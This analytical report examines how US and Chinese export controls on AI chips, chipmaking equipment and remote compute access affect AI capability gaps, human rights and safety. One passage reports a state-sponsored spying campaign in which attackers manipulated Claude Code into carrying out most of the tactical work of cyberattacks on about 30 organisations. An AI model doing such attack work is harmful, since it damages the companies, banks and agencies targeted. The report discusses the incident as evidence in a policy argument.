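# How Export Controls and Split AI Supply Chains Affect Human Rights and AI Safety

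## What is restricted, and what would count as a better or worse outcome

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad or to certain foreign persons. Governments have long used such laws on weapons parts and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to artificial intelligence. It mainly restricts the chips that supply compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) and the machines that make those chips, and its main concern is China. China has controls of its own and is trying to do without American technology. Deliberately reducing one country's technological dependence on another is called decoupling. Taken far enough, decoupling leads to fragmentation, in which one world supply chain splits into separate ones with their own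 chips, software, models and rules.

Officials usually defend these measures as national security policy. Whether they make AI development safer or more respectful of human rights depends a good deal on where in the supply chain a restriction falls.

### The supply chain, from design software to researchers

An AI chip begins as a design, which engineers draw up with electronic design automation (EDA) software, often using ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other firms. The United States holds 51% of world chip design and 68% of the combined market for design software and circuit blocks, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from around 2021, puts the American share of EDA software alone at 96%. Design is still hard to monopolise, because software moves more easily than machinery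 and because China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design their own logic chips.

Making a chip from a design requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. Each is about the size of a bus and costs some $150 million. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, reportedly used such equipment to produce fairly advanced chips. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead in machines that deposit thin films of material or etch them away. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* records Chinese gains in polishing,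 etching and deposition equipment between 2019 and 2024, but lists lithography as still a critical constraint.

Manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the chain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. The United States has only 10% of wafer fabrication of all kinds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory. Epoch found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips, so memory and packaging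 limited production more that year. Both remain in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes how all three memory suppliers are effectively sold out and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Finished chips go into data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, but compute is a better measure because the count ignores size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on known computing clusters in May 2025, was about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Federal Reserve staff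 (2026), who also used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is out of public view.

AI models are more evenly spread across countries than the chips they run on. The Stanford index attributes 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea, though it draws on a hand-picked list rather than a full count.

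Researchers are the hardest part of the supply chain to count. The Stanford index finds more AI authors and inventors in the United States than in any other country, but these counts exclude China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China. American institutions also employ researchers educated in China. MacroPolo's 2023 update, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, found that people with first degrees from the United States or China together made up 75% of the top-tier researchers at those institutions.

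So the early steps depend on a few firms and very large machines, while the later ones depend on files and people, which move easily. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, written before the 2022 controls by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that chipmaking equipment was the promising target and that controls on general-purpose AI software would probably fail. It also warned against restricting chips before restricting the equipment, since that would push other countries to build their own chip factories.

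### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, power over exports from the United States, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can act quickly because a provision of the act, cited in its November 2026 notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, lets it issue a final rule without first asking for public comment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on dual-use goods, is far slower. Adding an item to its lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

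Export controls can depend on the item, the buyer, the use or the people involved. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of dual-use goods, software and technology, and an exporter may need a government licence to ship anything on it. The Entity List names organisations that cannot be sent controlled US goods without a licence, including Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if it will help to make advanced chips in China. American citizens and firms also need a licence to support advanced chip production there, even when the equipment is wholly foreign. If a laboratory in California shares controlled knowledge with a foreign national on its own premises, the law treats this as an export, known as a deemed export.

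These controls reach a Taiwanese factory selling to a Chinese customer only through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US law to goods that foreign companies make abroad if the goods are the direct product of US technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. BIS has widened the rule several times. Since December 2024 it has covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip, which includes any chip made with American machines. CSIS concludes that this takes in effectively every chip in the world. No ally has a comparable power. Despite the rule's reach, Washington has wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, because their companies make machines that US companies do not.

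BIS normally refuses licence applications reviewed under a presumption of denial, but has no default answer for those reviewed case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, one step below the company's best, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Under the licence conditions, shipments to China may not exceed half the volume of equivalent shipments to US customers, according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. BIS also requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer to screen its customers, and the applicant to list any remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this once the chips are in China, where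 buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies.

China has built a similar system. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that add to the country's economic security tools. The Export Control Law of 2020 allows Beijing to require licences for unlisted goods whose use might endanger China's "national security or national interests", terms that the law barely defines. A regulation of October 2024 added an equivalent of the Entity List.

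### The measures from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and American help in using that equipment. The Netherlands and Japan introduced licence requirements for chipmaking equipment in 2023. In October 2023 BIS restricted more chips and extended the licence requirement to certain foreign-headquartered companies wherever they take delivery, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* sets out. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 it issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires chip factories to check who they are making chips for, and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS declined to enforce from May 2025. BIS also tightened controls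 in 2025 on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended that rule in November; the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. The H200 decision followed in January 2026. In May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent still need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate. A directive on AI models came in June. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access, which means renting chips in another country over the internet, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

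### Rights outcomes and safety outcomes

The US government judges its controls by national security. BIS (2026) justified the November rule on those grounds, and organisations go on the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. Yet Tang and Tran point out that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. A measure could achieve any of these aims and still leave people less free or AI more dangerous.

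Rights outcomes are effects on privacy, expression, equal treatment, academic freedom and freedom from repression. The outcome is better, for example, if fewer people are under surveillance because a police force cannot get the chips for a city-wide face-recognition system. It is worse if a university keeps a doctoral student off a project because of the student's nationality.

Safety outcomes are effects on the chance and scale of harm from AI accidents, loss of control and misuse. If a developer feels sure of its lead and spends two extra months testing a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) before release, the risk of an accident falls, which is a better outcome. An example of a worse outcome is misuse by a criminal group that obtains a capable model with no safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's network.

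The same measure can push human rights and AI safety in opposite directions. A government that wants to know who is training very large models might require cloud companies to report any customer whose compute use exceeds a threshold. This could help safety, but customers can split their work to stay below the threshold. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted observed that if a training run can be spread over ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details, identities and hours of use across accounts to find the parts of a split run. Most of the customers under this extra scrutiny would be academics, start-ups and ordinary firms doing nothing wrong.

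How serious the conflict is depends on how many customers the threshold covers. Other members of the group replied that ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less compute than frontier training, so even a lowered threshold might not affect most customers. That is a fair point about today's workloads, but a fixed threshold will cover more people each year as computing needs grow. Exempting universities would protect researchers' privacy but would also give evaders a reason to pose as universities.

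### Compared with what?

Whether an outcome is better or worse should be judged against what would have happened without the control. Nobody can observe that, so people usually compare the years before October 2022 with the years after. But this comparison mixes the effects of the controls with the effects of the many other things that changed.

The AI boom is the largest of these changes. According to the Stanford index, world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold over three years. If a country under controls had increased its compute tenfold in that time, its share of the world total would have fallen by more than two-thirds, even though a before-and-after comparison of its compute would suggest that the controls had failed. But the fall in share would not show that the controls had worked, because the country might have lagged anyway for lack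 of money or electricity.

Chinese government policy is another confounder. China was trying to replace foreign technology before 2022, and the period in which Chinese toolmakers made their gains, 2019 to 2024, includes three years before the October 2022 rules. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators have approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases Chinese ones. So when a Chinese company buys fewer Nvidia chips, the cause may be US export controls, Chinese policy or both.

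The effects of export controls are also hard to judge because they take time to appear. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS. An earlier DeepSeek open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) reportedly used chips that the company had stockpiled before the first controls. These models are evidence of gaps in the early rules and of the skill of DeepSeek's engineers, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the later, tighter rules.

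The choice of starting year can also make a policy appear to have an effect when it has none. The Stanford index shows that arrivals of AI researchers and inventors in the United States have been falling since 2017, though their net flow into the country peaked in 2022 and then dropped by about 92% by 2025. Because the chip controls began in 2022, a comparison starting that year could make them look responsible for a decline that began earlier. The index also excludes talent in China, whom the US-China dispute would be most likely to deter.

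A sudden change soon after a specific rule is better evidence of the rule's effect than a long trend. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China after the tighter H20 controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That ranking is based on the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their real performance. Trade records allow another check, because two countries should report the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch considers this pattern consistent with smuggling, but such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port.

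Tracking named individuals avoids some of the problems with totals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions. This is good evidence about people who had already settled in the United States, but it leaves out those who never came, and the report finds some signs that their number is growing.

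Epoch used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate is based on a hypothetical shock and holds only to the extent that the shock and the tables are realistic.

Rights outcomes are less well documented, because customs officers count servers, not the people monitored by camera networks. Researchers have to rely on procurement notices, leaked files and interviews. These sources can show that a police force used a particular chip, but they seldom show what it would have bought if that chip had been unavailable.

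## How chip controls change who has computing power

Chip controls can affect surveillance, safety testing or anything else only if they change how much compute someone has. By December 2026 the US controls had changed this, but less than the rules on paper suggest, because Chinese companies got a large part of their compute from smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad. Closing both channels would roughly double the American advantage in compute, a gain probably worth about half a year of AI progress.

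### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which AI chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length. Chips typically work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length gives roughly the same score at each length. If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

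The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the controls began, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia often advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure depends on a shortcut for data full of zeros, which doesn't count under the rules.) The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The H20 performs only 296 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368.

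| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | TPP of 4,800 or more (the main licensing threshold)? | Within the January 2026 limits (TPP under 21,000, bandwidth under 6,500)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No |

The B300 was Nvidia's most powerful chip in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Both ratios give the B300 a TPP of about 56,000, so the table's figures are consistent with theirs.

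Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's full processing performance but a slower connection between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a slow connection is a handicap, but good engineers can work around much of it.

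BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended that option from November 2023. BIS dropped the connection speed condition and added one for performance density, partly to stop buyers from getting the same performance from a larger number of small chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now fell under the controls if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed the H20 to fall outside these controls. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, slightly below the 3.2 threshold.

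TPP measures arithmetic, which is only part of what an AI chip does. During inference, when a company runs a finished model for its users, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it was better at inference than its TPP alone would suggest. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, then agreed that summer to license it. The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

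A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, a problem that Cold War controls on computers had too. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the thresholds in force in 2025 limited Chinese buyers to a level that Nvidia's best chips had passed in 2020. Every new Nvidia product widened the gap between the best chips and those Chinese buyers could get, without any decision by BIS.

### From the H200 to rented chips

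President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. BIS put this into effect with its January 2026 rule, which set the TPP limit at 21,000, just above the MI325X's score of roughly 20,900. The H200 still needs a licence because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. An exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a BIS press release.

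The decision undid most of what the tighter thresholds had achieved, at least on paper. Before it, the B300 had 23.6 times the performance of the best chip a Chinese company could legally buy. Afterward it had 3.54 times, the same gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues find under the original 2022 rule. The gap in performance per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57. Performance per dollar is arguably the more useful measure, because a buyer who cannot get the best chip can buy more of a weaker one if the price is low enough.

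The licensed trade was short-lived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion of them, as its interim chief executive told investors on 17 November. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) adds that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

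By then the larger question was remote access. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences, but a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad instead of owning them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began to map how Chinese AI firms were renting Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc describes these rentals as legal.

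The rule that followed on 19 November regulates the chips rather than renting as such. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which may be spread over several linked data centres. By the scores above, that is about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, each with the same TPP as an H100. The threshold is therefore well below what a serious developer needs to train a large model, but a Chinese firm with more modest needs can still rent.

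BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It did so because the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

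### How much restricted compute reaches Chinese companies

Diversion means passing controlled goods to a buyer or use that the licence does not allow, and smuggling is the clearest case. Remote access was mostly a service that customers bought openly rather than a form of diversion, although Morrison Foerster note that BIS now makes disputable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements. Many published estimates combine diversion and remote access.

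Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. One Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, nearly twice the value of the licensed chips that Nvidia reported selling to China. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November.

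Estimates of smuggling alone vary widely by source. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz sets out Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which covers one route in 2024 and 2025. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis find at least $11 billion of smuggling in public trade statistics for 2026. They estimate that, in total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be around a million H100s.

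The SemiAnalysis figure deserves some caution. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. They reasonably infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine that many are AI servers, but this cannot give a precise count. SemiAnalysis also shares much of its underlying data only with paying clients. Still, prices this high are hard to explain with ordinary servers, and they support the same conclusion as Epoch's work.

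Remote access seems to be of similar size. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts it at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast is third-hand and dates from October, before the November rule. If it is even roughly right, though, rented chips were the fastest-growing part of Chinese compute, and BIS acted on the channel that mattered most. How well the rule works will depend on whether exporters and officials can find out where chips are and who is using them, so some people want chips that can report their location.

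### Rhodium Group's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares two directions US policy could take. The comparison uses the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 times by 2030, or to 3 times if China also expands its own chip production.

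In the enforcement scenario, Washington shuts off unlicensed remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows quickly.

Two comparisons make these numbers more believable. Epoch AI estimates that the United States received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of around 7. Grunewald thinks nearly half of Chinese compute is smuggled or rented. If so, taking it away should nearly double the gap, as Rhodium finds. The estimates may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

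Rhodium considers a muddle between the two scenarios the most likely outcome. That seems right, because within twelve months the same administration licensed the H200 and then issued the broadest new restriction of its term.

### From a compute gap to a time lag

A gap of 12 times sounds enormous. But the compute that developers use to train leading models has been growing so fast that a large ratio corresponds to a fairly short time. Suppose the leader's training compute multiplies by g every year, and a follower has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower then has what the leader had t years ago, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

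t = ln R / ln g

If g = 4, a gap of R = 6 puts the follower ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.3 years, behind the leader, and a gap of 12 puts it about 1.8 years behind. Doubling R always adds ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years, which is the time the leader takes to double its compute.

A g of 4 is at the fast end of the plausible range. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, which corresponds to a g between 4 and 2.3. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, a doubled gap would add 7 months, and at the slowest rate it would add 10.

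| Rhodium scenario | Gap | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, transactional | 7 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 2027, before strict enforcement | 6 | 16 months | 18 months |
| 2027, with strict enforcement | 12 | 22 months | 25 months |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese production | 3 | 10 months | 11 months |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese production | 5 | 14 months | 16 months |
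| 2030, enforcement, fast Chinese production | 5 | 14 months | 16 months |
| 2030, enforcement, slow Chinese production | 17 | 25 months | 28 months |

These lags are longer than those reported between actual models. Ahmed (November 2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and presents this as a worsening. The formula gives 16 months or more even for the gap that already existed.

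Algorithms account for some of the difference. A follower can read published research and skip the leader's failed experiments, so it needs less compute to reach the same result. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also lets a developer acquire abilities that someone else used their own compute to develop.

The lag also depends on how each country's chips are divided among developers. Rhodium's ratio compares whole countries, but a single developer trains each model. Suppose the United States has 12 units of compute, split equally among four leading developers, and China has one unit, all held by one company. The national ratio is 12 to 1, but each American developer has only 3 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and the lag at g = 4 falls from 22 months to 10. Several Chinese companies compete for chips, so the actual effect is smaller, but a government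 determined to catch up could concentrate the chips in one company.

All three omissions make the formula a poor guide to the size of the lag. It should be better at estimating how much a control adds to the lag, provided the other factors stay about the same. They may not, since American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months that BIS tightened its rules.

Another limitation works in the opposite direction. The logarithm is suited to estimating when a follower can train a given model, but not how widely the follower can use one. A country with a twelfth of the compute can run about a twelfth as many copies of the same model, however good its engineers are. The plain ratio better describes the gap for a police force that wants to analyse millions of video feeds, or a laboratory that wants thousands of AI agents working on research.

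### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The most direct evidence comes from two Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. That could be a longer delay than the half-year in the formula. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would lose another six months for every year the restriction lasted, though it could make each release a larger improvement.

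This forecast is about a complete loss of access, which has not happened, and it comes from people who may want the rule softened. But Moonshot also has investors to reassure, which gives it good reason not to exaggerate its troubles. The report at least shows how much one of China's best developers relied on chips it could not have imported.

Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, was already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributes part of the delay to American safeguards against distillation and expects the new chip rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

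In the same month, the company's flagship was late and its engineers found a way to get more from a smaller model, so each side of the argument can cite the same company. These examples are compatible. Engineers who cannot get more chips will work harder on using the ones they have, but that doesn't mean they end up ahead of where more chips would have put them.

DeepSeek, the usual example of controls that backfired, faced a fairly mild restriction under the 2022 rule. Its H800s had slow connections but all of the H100's processing performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek reorganised how the chips divided up the work to compensate. That was impressive, but a developer can hide a slow connection by careful scheduling much more easily than it can make up for having a twelfth of the chips.

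DeepSeek also published its methods. American developers could adopt them and apply them to far more compute, so the efficiency gain improved what everyone could do without closing much of the gap. Such gains matter more when the concern is whether a certain capability is available at all, because each one reduces the number of chips required. Some of the low cost of Chinese models probably came from distillation rather than efficient engineering.

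The claim about domestic chips is stronger, but it applies to demand more than to supply. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's products, they buy Huawei's, as they did after the H20 restrictions of 2025. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up this shift. It also cites another analyst who considers Huawei's and Cambricon's chips already adequate for many inference tasks. Software support for Chinese chips is growing too, and one open-source project lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei configurations.

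Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace those that export controls block. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) combine the performance of each chip with the number produced and find that Huawei will supply roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit the main ways it could expand. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still grow during that time. For example, if Nvidia's capacity grew tenfold, Huawei's could grow fourfold and the percentage would still fall that much.

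Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory keep it from serving most of them. People who argue that controls accelerate Chinese self-reliance tend to have the first kind in mind. SMIC reported monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers (in eight-inch equivalents) in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, but that total covers every kind of chip the company makes and can mislead readers about its capacity for advanced chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and expects the gap between the top American and Chinese models to "persist for quite some time". The concession carries some weight because Tao interviewed Xiang for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to play down the effect of American policy.

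Del Sozzo and colleagues are more sceptical. They see little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by controls will last long, and they note that Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly. They may be right about the long run, but a gap that closes in ten years would still cover the period in which many AI companies expect their most important advances.

Rhodium's figures for 2030 allow a rough test of the idea that strict controls backfire by speeding up Chinese chip production. The gap is fivefold both under the transactional policy with slow Chinese production and under strict enforcement with fast Chinese production. So even if strict enforcement were the only reason Chinese production took off, the United States would have a larger lead in 2027 and about the same lead in 2030 as under the softer policy. Strict enforcement does worse than the softer policy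 only if Chinese production grows faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case, or after 2030, when a China with a working chip industry of its own would have little need for American licences.

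## The security case for separating the two AI industries

The value of a six-month lead in AI depends on what a country can do with it. Three weeks before the first chip controls, American officials began to argue publicly that a lead was very valuable. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that in advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Before that, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), Washington had refused exports likely to serve a military purpose or to make the United States lose its edge in technologies with military uses. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce Department official, called Sullivan's speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls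 Explained*.

The case for getting that lead by separating the two countries' AI industries has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that leads in it a decisive military, intelligence and cyber advantage.
2. Compute is the input that a rival can least easily replace.
3. A one-party state would use the advantage to coerce other countries and repress its own people.
4. Depending on a rival's hardware or models is dangerous in itself.

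*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, gives the fullest statement of all four (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He previously worked for the Biden administration and presented its technology strategy at a Brookings (2022) event a week before the October 2022 rule. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them, just as Nvidia has one in selling to them.

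### Does a lead in AI become military power?

When it introduced the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put military reasons first. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Some of these uses are ordinary scientific computing and don't depend on language models. In a 2025 letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025), former officials from the first Trump administration and other security experts called the loosening of chip controls "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military edge in AI.

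Chhabra's best evidence is about cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI did roughly 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions.

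This case is good evidence that AI helps spies, but weaker evidence for chip controls. The attackers used an American model over the internet, so a wider American lead in chips would not have stopped them. A better American model might even have made them more effective. Chhabra answers that the United States and its allies need the best AI for defence. That is reasonable, but they also have to install it before an attacker finds a weak point.

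The same testimony contains the main reason to doubt that a lead in models will produce military power. A better model may quickly find weaknesses in an enemy's network, but a country still needs shipyards to replace lost ships. Chhabra says that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. He concludes that China may be "far better positioned" to exploit powerful AI for both military mobilisation and civilian manufacturing. The United States could run out of critical munitions within weeks.

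A lead in AI models should matter soonest in cyber operations and intelligence analysis, where the product is software, and last where military strength depends on factories. This advantage is serious, but it would be decisive only if AI became capable enough to make up for a much smaller industrial base, which no existing system has done.

### Compute as the hardest input to replace

Chhabra compares China and the United States on energy, talent and compute, the three things a country needs to build leading models. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Its grid has 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically have a margin of 15%. China also produces far more graduates in science and engineering. It lags seriously only in compute, and Chhabra calls access to chips and chipmaking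 tools the most significant factor Washington can control.

He also cites Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies" for AI. The admission is some evidence of a shortage, although a leader calling for a national effort has a reason to emphasize weaknesses.

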